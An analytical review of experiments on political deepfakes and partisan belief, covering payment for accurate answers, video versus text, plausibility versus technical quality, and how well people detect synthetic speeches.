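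Applying the bell-curve method from the Talarico example to the Study 1 percentages gives a rough estimate of truth sensitivity. Without payment, it was about 0.42 for congenial messages and 0.38 for uncongenial ones. With payment, it rose to 0.61 and 0.58. Paid participants were somewhat better at telling true from false, and about equally good at it for both kinds of message. The difference between the acceptance thresholds for congenial and uncongenial messages fell from 0.71 without payment to 0.48 with it, so about two-thirds of the difference remained. All four sensitivities are low compared with the invented example, where viewers had a sensitivity of 1 even with the better fake.

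The larger payment in Study 2 reduced the overall gap by 22%, compared with 34% for the 10-cent payment in Study 1. The two studies recruited people from different sites, so this doesn't show that larger payments work less well. But it is hard to reconcile with widespread pretense, because if insincere participants had found 10 cents too little, the larger payment should have changed many more answers. Stein and colleagues calculate that the remaining bias cost the average paid participant in Study 2 $7.20, or 57% of the bonus they would have earned without it.

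Participants who had no idea whether a message was true might still have chosen the answer that suited their politics. Study 3, with 592 people from Prolific, tested this by making "false" a safe answer that neither earned nor lost money. Answering "true" earned a reward if the message was true and incurred a penalty if it was false. Someone who cares only about money should answer "true" when the chance that the message is true exceeds the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty.

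| Reward and penalty for answering "true" | Confidence needed | Gap surviving, true messages | Gap surviving, false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 and $0.50 | 25% | 73% | 64% |
| $1.50 and $1.50 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| $0.50 and $1.50 | 75% | 61% | 56% |

Even when the payoffs should have led people to call a message true only if they were at least 75% confident, more than half of the partisan gap remained. Stein and colleagues infer that participants held many of their mistaken beliefs with confidence. That seems right for a good share of those beliefs, provided participants understood the odds. But the gap was smallest under the harshest rule, so some of it seems to come from hunches people won't back with money.

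Participants could also have earned money by guessing what social scientists believe. A conservative who expected academic findings to lean left might have accepted a liberal message without believing it. This would make the gap measured with payment smaller than the real difference in beliefs, so Stein and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound. Looking up the answers would also shrink the gap. The researchers couldn't rule this out, but widespread searching should have reduced the gap much more than payment did. Their samples did not represent the US population, and the conservatives were less conservative than US conservatives overall. A sample with more strongly conservative participants might well have shown a wider gap.

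It is less clear that people are especially sincere about new claims. Stein and colleagues did not test familiar claims alongside new ones, and their reductions of 34% and 22% are close to the average in Graham's review. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes better support, from an experiment Graham ran in April and May 2025. More than 2,800 Americans predicted economic figures the government had not yet published, so no one could look up the answers. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 when a correct prediction earned $2. The difference could easily be due to chance. Paid participants spent longer on the questions and searched for information more often, but this didn't bring the two parties' predictions together.

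### Where paid partisans look for answers

People who sincerely want the right answer can still choose a source that misleads them. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let participants choose an article to read before answering each question, and paid some of them for correct answers. Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that the 2,700 participants judged statements such as the claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016, and that for each topic they could pick a left-leaning source, a right-leaning source, a specialist source or one of two mainstream outlets.

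Payment narrowed the partisan gap in answers only modestly and did not change which sources people chose. If people had been picking partisan outlets just to show loyalty, some should have switched once a wrong answer cost them money. Peterson and Iyengar also tracked the web browsing of 855 participants who agreed to it, and found similar partisan differences in their normal reading.

Peterson and Iyengar repeated the experiment in July 2020 with questions about COVID-19, where a mistaken belief could endanger a person's health. They report in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* that Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning source. Offering 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer again left these choices almost unchanged. Correct answers rose by about 1 point with the smaller payment and 3 points with the larger one. The articles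 were real coverage, and those from partisan outlets sometimes left out the fact needed to answer the question, so readers who chose their own side's outlet could miss a payment without realizing why.

Peterson and Iyengar favor motivated reasoning as the explanation for their 2021 results. The COVID-19 paper is rightly more cautious, because a Republican who honestly considers Fox News the most accurate source would choose it with or without payment. Payment can show that a belief is sincere, but not whether it came from motivation or from years of exposure to different information.

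### When the fake is new

A newly released fake resembles Stein's messages more than it resembles a debunked headline. When a campaign first posts a fabricated speech, no fact-check exists for viewers to read or remember, so they can compare the clip only with what they already think of the politician. Those who say it is real probably believe it. Threatening to penalize them for spreading falsehoods would do little good, because they don't think the clip is false.

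Once fact-checkers and news outlets have exposed a fake, a larger share of the people who still call it real will know that it isn't, and more of the partisan gap will reflect loyalty to a side rather than belief. Surveys about "King James" on the day of its release and on election day could therefore find the same percentage of people calling it real, even if fewer of them believed it by election day.

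Stein's messages were only text, whereas viewers can inspect a video for signs of fakery. A Republican who notices that the fake Talarico's lips don't match his words has a reason to doubt the clip, even if he tells a pollster it is real. Paying him to answer accurately might get him to admit that doubt. A flawless fake would give him no such reason, so payment should close less of the partisan gap for a good fake than for a crude one, though none of these experiments tested this.

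## A fake Elizabeth Warren scandal shown as video, audio and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether video convinces more people than text making the same false claim. They used invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. One would expect video to be more convincing because it includes the politician's face and voice.

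They ran two experiments in fall 2020 with the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Washington University in St. Louis, Lucas's university, gives the published percentages in its summary, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Nieman Lab quotes at length from a 2021 draft of the paper, which describes the experiments more fully and has slightly different percentages.

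### Making the scandals

The researchers hired a professional Warren impersonator and filmed the performances in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. To write the lines, they studied real "hot mic" scandals, in which a microphone picks up something a politician did not mean to broadcast. They wanted statements that sounded like Warren and that viewers would not dismiss at once. Price (2021) lists five of these statements in *How powerful are deepfakes in spreading misinformation?* In one, the impersonator calls Joe Biden a pedophile, and in another she calls Donald Trump one. The others revive an old controversy about Warren identifying as indigenous, start a new one about LGBTQ people, and have Warren abandon her position on student debt.

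Participants scrolled through a feed that looked like Facebook and contained real news stories about the Democratic primary candidates. Some feeds also included one of the scandals, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a text headline. Others included a skit of the impersonator performing the scandal without the deepfake, so viewers could see that it was an impersonation. Another group saw a real attack ad against Warren, and a control group saw only the news stories.

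The skit did not show a synthetic Warren, so belief in it gives a baseline for how far the story persuades people by itself. The ad gives a second baseline by showing what campaigns can already do to an opponent's reputation without fabricating anything.

### Who believed it, and who thought less of Warren

The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the headline 42%. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 950 people, and chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points between two formats. The video could have been slightly more or less convincing than the headline, but it is very unlikely to have been much more convincing.

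In the 2021 draft, giving the impersonator Warren's face raised belief from 30% for the skit to 47% for the deepfake. But the deepfake did no better than a headline that showed no face. One explanation is that people mainly judged whether Warren would say such a thing, and the words were the same in every format. A headline also has no lip movements that could look wrong.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandals, as were people with more sexist attitudes. Within each of these groups, the format made very little difference. If headline, audio and video count as steps toward greater realism, the added realism produced neither broad persuasion nor reinforcement, which would have widened the gap between the parties. But splitting the sample by party leaves perhaps 400 people from each side per format, so the estimated change in that gap between formats has a margin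 of error of about 10 points. The experiment could easily have missed modest reinforcement.

The researchers measured the effect on Warren's reputation with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. In the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than people who saw no fake. The draft describes the differences between video and the other formats as null, and Nieman Lab concluded that viewers of the deepfake thought no worse of Warren than readers of the headline.

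That goes too far, because the data, though compatible with equal effects, fit better with the video doing more harm. The deepfake lowered her rating by 2.9 points more than the headline did and by 2.6 points more than the audio did. The headline's implied effect was a drop of about 1.6 points, so the video's estimated effect was nearly three times as large. The difference between video and headline narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), with a 95% confidence interval running from slightly below zero to about six points.

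The deepfake did not lower opinions of Warren significantly more than the attack ad did. According to Washington University in St. Louis, people aged 65 or older reacted more negatively to the fakes than younger people did, although both groups were equally good at detecting them. The older people may have disliked the content more, which a detection test would not measure.

### Sorting eight clips

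In the second experiment, the same people looked through eight news videos and had to say which were deepfakes. The fakes varied in quality, setting and the politician they targeted, and some people saw more of them than others did. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants whether their first feed had included a deepfake, and gave some a short lesson in media literacy.

According to the draft, participants classified 55% of the videos correctly on average, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. If half the clips were fake and participants favored neither answer, 55% would correspond to a truth sensitivity of about 0.25. Stein's unpaid participants scored about 0.4 with text.

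Accuracy varied widely between clips. Only 21% of participants correctly identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan in a presidential debate, while 89% recognized that a video of Trump announcing his resignation before the election was fake. Viewers could recognize the Trump video as fake without studying his face, because such an announcement would have been the biggest news story in the country. The 89% therefore reflects how well people follow the news more than their ability to detect synthetic video.

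Lucas finds it reassuring that a deepfake becomes less credible as the event it shows becomes more controversial, because this limits how much scandal it can cause. But a campaign can choose a script that is both damaging and plausible. The researchers did this for Warren, and their scripts deceived more than 40% of people. The near-quotations in the fake Talarico sermon would likewise have given many viewers little reason to doubt it.

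People who knew more about politics were no better than others at recognizing the fake Warren scandals in the first experiment, but they did best in the sorting task, where they classified about 60% of the eight clips correctly. The draft reports that political knowledge improved accuracy by about the same amount for all clips, including the fakes, which nobody had seen before, so the advantage probably didn't come from having seen the genuine clips on the news. Being asked to look for fakes probably led people to use knowledge they had not applied while scrolling. More reflective people also did better at sorting, as Pennycook and Rand would expect.

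Accuracy varied most with digital literacy and was roughly 25% higher for each one-unit increase on the researchers' scale. Washington University in St. Louis presents education as the key to countering deepfakes. But the researchers measured digital literacy and did not assign it, so some of the difference may come from other traits that digitally literate people share. Barari and colleagues did randomly assign short lessons and reminders about accuracy, and found that these reduced the effects of deepfakes only sometimes and only somewhat. Years of experience online may teach people things that a brief lesson can't, but this experiment doesn't show that teaching digital skills would produce the same gain.

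### Partisans doubted genuine footage

Republicans and Democrats were about equally good at identifying the deepfakes. They disagreed much more about the real videos. The table shows the percentage of each party who accepted each of three real clips as genuine. The figures for the third clip come from the 2021 draft.

| Genuine clip | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
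| Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 | 81% | 58% | 23 points |
| Trump calling Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, "Tim Apple" | 51% | 87% | 36 points |

People doubted clips that embarrassed their own side, and Democrats also doubted one that made Trump look responsible. Lucas interprets this as motivated reasoning and warns that the existence of deepfakes may lead people to distrust real media, which would add to the liar's dividend.

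The idea that people need less evidence to accept congenial clips, as Hubeny and colleagues found with invented teams, does not fit this pattern well. If Democrats demanded more evidence before accepting anything that embarrassed Obama, they would demand it of fake clips too, so a deepfake as convincing as the real footage should split the parties by the same 30 points. Less convincing fakes would shrink the gap but not eliminate it. With the same difference in thresholds, a fake that only about 13% of people accepted overall would still be accepted by about 21% of one party and 5% of the other.

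Differences in what partisans had already heard explain the contrast more easily. In 2012, a microphone caught Obama telling Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, that he would have more flexibility after the election. Conservatives brought this up again years later when Trump's dealings with Russia were in the news, so by 2020 Republicans had probably heard about it more often than Democrats had. Trump's critics had similarly drawn attention to "Tim Apple". No one in either party had seen the deepfakes before, because the researchers had just made them. If partisans were relying on what they remembered, they would disagree about the real clips and agree about the fakes, as they did.

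Barari and colleagues anticipated this objection in the draft. They pointed out that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had both covered the real events and that some of the clips had gone viral, so everyone should have been familiar with them. Yet only half of Republicans accepted the Obama footage, although they had no partisan reason to doubt it. Many people evidently did not recognize the clip, and one side could have recognized it more often than the other because they had seen it more often or remembered it better.

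Viewers who had never seen a clip could still disagree about whether it was real for reasons other than motivation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection is that prior beliefs can also produce such disagreement. For example, a Democrat who had spent months hearing Trump play down the virus would find a speech urging caution out of character.

Nieman Lab proposes a third explanation, that some partisans were judging whether a clip was fair. One of the real videos was a compilation of Biden stuttering at campaign appearances. A Democrat could accept that all the footage was genuine but call the video fake because they thought the editing misrepresented him. Unlike someone responding expressively, this person sincerely believes their answer, but they have answered a different question. Asking whether Biden had spoken the words in the video would have made such answers less likely.

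These clips can't separate motivated reasoning from the effect of different information. Showing people genuine footage that had never been broadcast would help, because neither side could remember it. Comparing people who recalled a clip with people who didn't would also help, though less. Thaler's experiment makes it likely that motivation contributed something. But different information explains the contrast between real and fake clips better than it explains the other results, even though that contrast looks like the most striking evidence for motivated reasoning.

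Belief in deepfakes sometimes differs by party too. In the first experiment, Republicans were more willing to believe the Warren scandals. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that believability ratings for deepfaked statements by Joe Biden also differed by party, and clearly differed between conservatives and liberals. The deepfakes in the sorting task may have divided people less because some, like Clinton's remark about taxes, gave neither side much reason to care.

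### Does video have an advantage over text?

Other researchers have found more of an advantage for video than Barari and colleagues did, though the result depends on whether they measured belief or persuasion. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured both by testing 72 existing clips, mostly political ads, on 7,609 Americans. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript of it or saw nothing. The researchers then asked whether the events had really happened (for example, whether Bernie Sanders "actually said" that public college tuition should be free) and whether the participant agreed with the message.

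Compared with the transcript, video raised belief by 0.26 standard deviations in one study and 0.28 in the other, but it moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 and 0.11 more. Across the messages, video's largest advantage in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. These effects were similar for people of different parties.

On the bell curve, an increase of 0.27 standard deviations would raise belief from 42% to about 53%. Barari's experiment was large enough to detect an 11-point advantage but didn't find one. The results may differ partly because of the text. Wittenberg and colleagues used a word-for-word transcript with descriptions of the picture, which is odd to read and less familiar than a news headline, and they acknowledge that ordinary writing might be more compelling. The other likely reason is that their clips were real and had none of a deepfake's flaws.

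In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos implicating an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged attitudes and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. Deepfakes and cheapfakes both had this effect. This seems to contradict Barari and colleagues outright, but the two experiments are closer than their conclusions suggest, because video also hurt Warren more than text did in the 2021 draft's estimates. Warren was already famous, and most participants probably had a settled opinion of her, which may have made the difference harder to see.

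A video can also do damage without convincing people that it is real, so deception rates alone don't capture all of its effects. *Beyond Credibility* showed 802 people a deepfake, a cheapfake or a genuine video in a false context, all with the same politician and false message. People found the deepfake and the cheapfake low in credibility, but both still left a false impression of the facts, and the deepfake made people think worse of the politician.

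Two comparisons published in 2026 found that video had at most a limited advantage. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested two false news stories on 982 Americans. One said a missile had struck flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other reported an invented peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories appeared as text alone, with AI-generated still images, or with real video taken out of context.

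The format made no difference to how credible people found the MH370 story. For the Ukraine story, people found the version with real video more credible than the text, while AI images rarely did better than the other formats. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that footage taken out of context can seem like plausible evidence on polarizing issues. The amount of authentic footage available probably matters too. Viewers had seen many real videos of Putin and Zelenskyy by the December 2023 experiment, but no one has footage of what happened to MH370.

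This experiment did not include AI-generated video, so its result for AI images doesn't establish how deepfakes compare with text. It also had nine groups, including controls, with only about 110 people in each if they were equal in size, so an advantage as small as the one Wittenberg and colleagues found could have gone undetected in the MH370 story. In exploratory results, Hameleers and van der Meer also found that people considered a story more credible when it fit their partisan beliefs about the issue, so credibility did not depend on format alone.

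The other comparison, *Let's Get Reel* (2026), did use AI video. It tested whether video would make the scenarios in international relations surveys more effective. Participants were given a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone or a short text. The video's effects were indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and slightly weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions and the largest changes in foreign policy preferences. The video and both long texts did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

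The short text's poor results suggest that the amount of detail mattered more than whether people watched or read the material. The study tested persuasion, though, and the researchers weren't trying to pass the video off as a recording of a real event. The result agrees with the small effect on attitudes that Wittenberg and colleagues found, but it can't show whether a current AI video would deceive more people than a headline.

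### What fakes from 2020 can show about current ones

In 2020, making a convincing deepfake of Warren required an impersonator, a film set and help from industry. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used clips that Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney generated from written prompts, mostly 5 to 10 seconds long. Such clips are far easier to make, and they can show events without a politician in them. One showed a hurricane through a car windshield, with the rough look of handheld footage. But Midjourney's clips were silent, and the sound in many of the others obviously didn't match the picture.

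The Warren experiment's detection rates go out of date quickly. Some of the 2020 fakes had faults unrelated to the face. Nieman Lab noticed that the captions imitating CNN and Fox News had the wrong typeface or spacing, which a regular viewer of those channels might have spotted. Such details would be easy to fix now. The experiment compared video, audio and text, and was not designed to isolate the effect of video quality. One way to do that is to use fakes made to different production standards, such as the homemade ones in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*.

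Other results depend less on the technology. A headline deceived 42% of people without any synthetic media, and better video generators don't change that result. People will probably also continue to judge a clip partly by whether its message is plausible, so a flawless video of a president resigning will not fool many people for long if the president is still giving speeches.

The equal deception rates for video and text are harder to apply to current deepfakes. If visible flaws canceled out an advantage of video, a current deepfake could be more like Wittenberg's genuine clips and deceive about 10 percentage points more people than text, without changing many more opinions. If people doubted the Warren videos mainly because of what she said, removing the flaws would increase deception less. Viewers may also have become more suspicious of all video in the six years since.

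The genuine clips may be a better guide to how partisans would treat a fake with no visible flaws, because viewers who can't tell such a fake from a real recording have to judge them the same way. Republicans and Democrats disagreed most about the real recordings. If that was because they wanted different answers or had different opinions of the politician, improving a fake could widen the gap between them. But if they disagreed because one side remembered the footage, a new fake would not divide them in the same way, since neither side could have seen it before.

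## Homemade and paid-for deepfakes of Irish politicians: does quality change belief?

A deepfake's technical quality is how closely its picture and sound resemble a real recording, and its plausibility is how well its message fits what people know about the politician. Better AI improves technical quality, but anyone who knows a politician's record can write a plausible script. The Warren experiment did not isolate the effect of either.

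### What a student could make

For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, the psychologist Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to quickly make the most convincing political deepfakes he could. He had no special training or equipment and used tools and instructions that anyone could find online. The experiment also used a higher-quality deepfake from a paid service. The fakes told plausible but damaging invented stories about Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin.

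In *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, Hedrih (2025) describes a study of 443 native English speakers living in Ireland. Participants first saw a true story about Prime Minister Micheál Martin visiting Gaza, then a fake story about Harris or McDonald, then a true story about the other one. The fake came as text, as audio, or as video with a headline and text. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them.

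Six percent of people who read the text had a false memory, meaning they claimed to remember the invented event, compared with 14% of those who got homemade audio or video and 25% of those who saw the paid-for version.

Those figures suggest that quality matters, but they come from a small number of people. If the researchers divided participants evenly between text, audio, homemade video and paid video, each group had about 110 people, and the three percentages represent roughly 7, 15 and 28 of them. The 11-point difference between homemade and paid video would then have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. The fakes also came from only one student and one paid service, and a more skilled student might have made a video that people believed as often as the paid one.

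A false memory also differs from a belief that the clip is real. Someone might say they remember a story because it resembles others they have read, and only later wonder whether it is true. When the researchers asked at the end which stories were fake, 76% to 78% of participants identified the invented one, but 33% also called a true story fake. Converting these percentages to positions on a bell curve gives a truth sensitivity of about 1.2, far higher than the roughly 0.25 in the Warren researchers' sorting task. Irish viewers may have reasoned that they would have heard about a real scandal involving such prominent politicians. The researchers had also just asked whether any of the stories seemed false, which may have made participants more suspicious.

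The effects on voting intentions did not increase with technical quality. According to Hedrih, the paid deepfake reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, but the audio-only version reduced it by 31%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 20% for deepfakes, so the exact size of the drop is unclear. None of the fakes about McDonald affected voting intentions. Opinions of her may have been more settled, or her invented scandal may have been less damaging. Each politician had a different story, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

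The researchers told participants the truth after the first session and invited some back a week later. They found no lasting change in beliefs or memories among the 300 people who returned, and between 86% and 92% could identify the fake story from the first session. A prompt, clear correction seems to have worked well, but people who see a deepfake during a campaign may never get a correction.

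Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that video plants more false memories than text. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn showed 682 people fake news as text, text with a photograph or text with a deepfake, and the deepfakes did not produce significantly more false memories. Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* describes a later study by Murphy's group, in which simple text descriptions of nonexistent movie remakes produced false memories at rates similar to deepfake clips. Even in the Irish experiment, deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, much as Barari and colleagues had found for belief in the Warren scandals.

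### Changing only the technical quality

Before the Irish experiment, almost no one had tested technical quality directly. Ching and Twomey, who also worked on that experiment, searched with colleagues for peer-reviewed studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behavior (*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, 2025). Their search, which ran to April 2024, found 2,004 papers, of which 22 were relevant. None of the 22 examined how a deepfake's effect depends on its resolution, sound, visual flaws or realism.

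Only six of the 22 studies compared deepfakes with text, or text and photos. Four of these found no advantage for deepfakes in credibility or false memories, while the other two found that people rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid. The deepfakes varied widely in quality, so perhaps only the better ones had an advantage. It is hard to tell, because only four studies reported checking how credible their deepfakes were as a measure of quality, and many did not release the videos.

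Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, came closer to isolating technical quality. They filmed an actor giving a lesson about viruses and showed different versions of the video to Americans in three experiments in 2023. They chose an unknown presenter and a politically neutral subject, and removed a part about COVID-19, to limit the influence of motivated reasoning.

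In one experiment, 333 people saw either the original video or a version with a semitransparent copy of the picture drifting over it. Of the 171 people who saw the version with this defect, 126 thought someone had digitally altered the video. The defect lowered the average credibility rating only from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

Another experiment, with 365 people, replaced the actor's face, voice or both with synthetic ones. Credibility fell from 6.18 for the original to 5.64 when both were synthetic. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not lower it significantly. Of the people who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% thought it was altered, but so did 14% of those who saw the original. People who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible, whether or not they were right.

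The untouched recording gives an idea of how credible a flawless deepfake with the same script could be. By that measure, removing every flaw would have raised credibility by 0.54 points, about half a standard deviation. Some of this difference may have come from the new face and voice rather than the flaws, since viewers could have found the original presenter more appealing.

Quality might matter more for a political scandal. The virus lesson was true and gave viewers little reason to object, so even the fully synthetic version scored close to the top of the scale. People watching a clip that embarrasses their own party have a motive to look for flaws, and a bad lip movement would give them an excuse to reject it. Removing the flaw could then raise belief most among those viewers, which would narrow the partisan gap. The experiment used a neutral subject, which makes the effect of quality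 easier to isolate but means the experiment can't test this possibility.

### A more advanced technique can look less real

Researchers have also compared deepfakes with cheapfakes, but deepfakes are not always higher in quality. Cheapfakes often contain real footage and a real voice, so they can look and sound more authentic than a deepfake made with a phone app.

*Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment in Austria that used videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All the misleading versions supported the false claim that she mainly welcomes Christian refugees from Ukraine. The researchers started with a genuine interview about Christianity in Europe, which one group saw with an accurate caption and another with a caption making the false claim. For the cheapfake, the researchers added audio from other interviews in which she had said that Christian refugees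 were welcome. For the deepfake, a professional impersonator recorded a more explicit statement, and the app Reface matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. The paper lists the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and effect sizes fit 2.73, so two digits were probably swapped.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favors Christian refugees | Opinion of her integrity |
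|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake used the most advanced technique but was the least credible. The researchers suspect that the impersonator's voice contributed to this. People who saw it still believed the claim about as strongly as those who saw the cheapfake, and the difference between 4.01 and 4.25 could easily be due to chance. An additional analysis found no sign that a fake had to seem credible to leave a false belief. If that is right, a technically better deepfake could look much more credible without making many more people believe its message. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers measured credibility and belief at the same time, and the experiment did not include a better deepfake.

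*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) similarly found that deepfakes were less credible than cheapfakes with a comparable anti-immigration message. People found neither kind of video more credible than the same disinformation in text. Hameleers tested cheapfakes and deepfakes in separate experiments, so differences between the two groups of participants may have affected the comparison.

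In a third comparison, *Perception and deception* (2023), Ahmed and Chua randomly assigned Americans to see video deepfakes, audio deepfakes or cheapfakes. Participants were especially willing to share the video deepfakes, according to Ching and colleagues' review. People can share a clip without believing it, for example because it is funny or strange. Participants with higher cognitive ability were less likely to believe or share the fakes in any format.

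### How far a fake can stray from the politician's views

Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, varied the message but kept the production the same. A visual effects specialist made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the US House of Representatives, from the same real footage. In the plausible one, she urged Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or expressed sympathy for the other side.

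In July 2022, 601 Americans saw one of these deepfakes or a genuine video of Pelosi. The researchers asked participants to write down their thoughts and then sorted the answers. They did not ask whether the video was real, because the question could have made people suspicious. The table shows how people responded to the deepfakes, and its last three rows give the reasons for their doubts.

| Response | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
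|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Reason: Pelosi seemed insincere | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| Reason: the video seemed artificial | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| Reason: the views didn't match hers | 5.8% | 47.1% |

Plausibility raised acceptance by 31 percentage points, a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations on the bell curve. The shift was about 0.4 for the change from homemade to paid video in Ireland and 0.5 for the change from synthetic to real in the virus lesson. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the three experiments measured different things and few real forgers would have Pelosi attack her own party. They do suggest that plausible content can matter at least as much as good software.

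Many doubts about the plausible deepfake were about Pelosi herself rather than whether the video was real. Some viewers thought she was reading from a script or saying things she didn't mean, and one said she looked as if she was speaking "under duress". These people took an odd performance as evidence about her character, so a technical flaw can hurt a politician if viewers blame her for it instead of suspecting the video.

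People also complained about artificial footage much more often when the message was implausible, even though the researchers had made all three videos in the same way. Viewers may have examined the picture more closely because the words surprised them, or they may have mentioned flaws to justify a decision they had already made. Either way, a viewer's rating of a deepfake's technical quality partly reflects what they think of its message. If a survey asks people how realistic a clip looks and whether they believe it, the answers will be related even if production quality has no effect on belief. To test for that effect, researchers need to vary the production quality themselves, as Wegmann and colleagues did.

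*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands saw deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Participants found a realistic deepfake with a plausible message much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones hurt the politician's standing more. A forger may therefore have to choose between a remark that many people believe and a more extreme one that fewer believe but leaves a worse impression.

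### Does better quality move one side more?

The same message, such as the fake sermon in "King James", can be plausible to one party and implausible to the other. A technically better version might persuade only the side that thinks the words are in character for the speaker. This would be reinforcement, but it could come entirely from prior beliefs, without any motivated reasoning.

In the Pelosi experiment, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how well they recognized the deepfakes, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an odds ratio of about 0.06, a huge difference between the parties, to 1.6 in the opposite direction. Hameleers and colleagues also report that 36.2% of the responses showed a concern with accuracy and only 4.1% rejected the video out of dislike for Pelosi. These percentages are weak evidence against motivated reasoning,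 because if Kunda is right that people engaged in it feel objective, they will attribute their doubts to lip movements or past speeches whatever the real cause.

None of these studies reports the interaction between technical quality and partisanship, which is needed to tell reinforcement from broad persuasion. The virus lesson had no political side, and the Pelosi deepfakes did not differ in production. Hedrih does not report the Irish results separately for supporters of Harris's party and supporters of McDonald's. The Irish experiment was also too small to measure the interaction precisely. With 110 people per version, split equally between the two sides, the margin of error would be about 21 points. An experiment with similar false-memory rates would need roughly 480 people from each side for each version, or about 1,900 in total, to reliably detect a 10-point difference between the sides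 in the effect of a better fake.

The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the format or the technique. Ching and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people found a deepfake more credible when it agreed with their ideology, but the gap was no wider than the gap for text. In *Beyond Credibility*, people's views on immigration did not change how credible they found the fakes or how strongly they believed the claim about von der Leyen. The researchers acknowledge that their questions about immigration in general may have missed feelings about Ukrainian refugees, so this is not a strong test.

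The researchers did find one interaction. Participants who were more opposed to immigration judged von der Leyen more harshly after seeing the deepfake, perhaps because it showed her welcoming refugees. The deepfake seems to have reinforced an existing dislike without a corresponding change in belief. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it was one of several they tried, so the result (p = 0.033) could well be a fluke.

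## Telling synthetic video from real as the generators improved

Removing a fake's flaws makes it more convincing only if viewers were noticing them. Sorting tasks like the one in the Warren study can measure whether they were. In 2021, people could usually tell a fake presidential speech from a real one. By 2026, at least one generator produced short silent clips that people called fake no more often than real footage.

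### How much the voice and face gave away

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants and 44 political speeches. Of these, 32 were presented as speeches by Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and half of the 32 were real. To make the fakes, the researchers wrote new speeches, had voice actors read them, and used software to match the lips in genuine footage of each president to the recording. Some speeches fit the president's known politics and others went against them.

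Participants got each speech in a randomly chosen format. A transcript contains only the words, so any higher accuracy in the other formats must come from how the speaker sounds or looks. The table shows the percentage of speeches that people classified correctly.

| Format | Actors' voices, 2021 (501 people) | Cloned voices, 2023 (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
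| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

In 2021, people were right 57% of the time with the words alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding sound and picture raised their accuracy by another 29 points. For the 2023 experiment, the researchers improved the pictures and replaced the actors' voices with software trained on the presidents' voices. Sound and picture together then added only 16 points.

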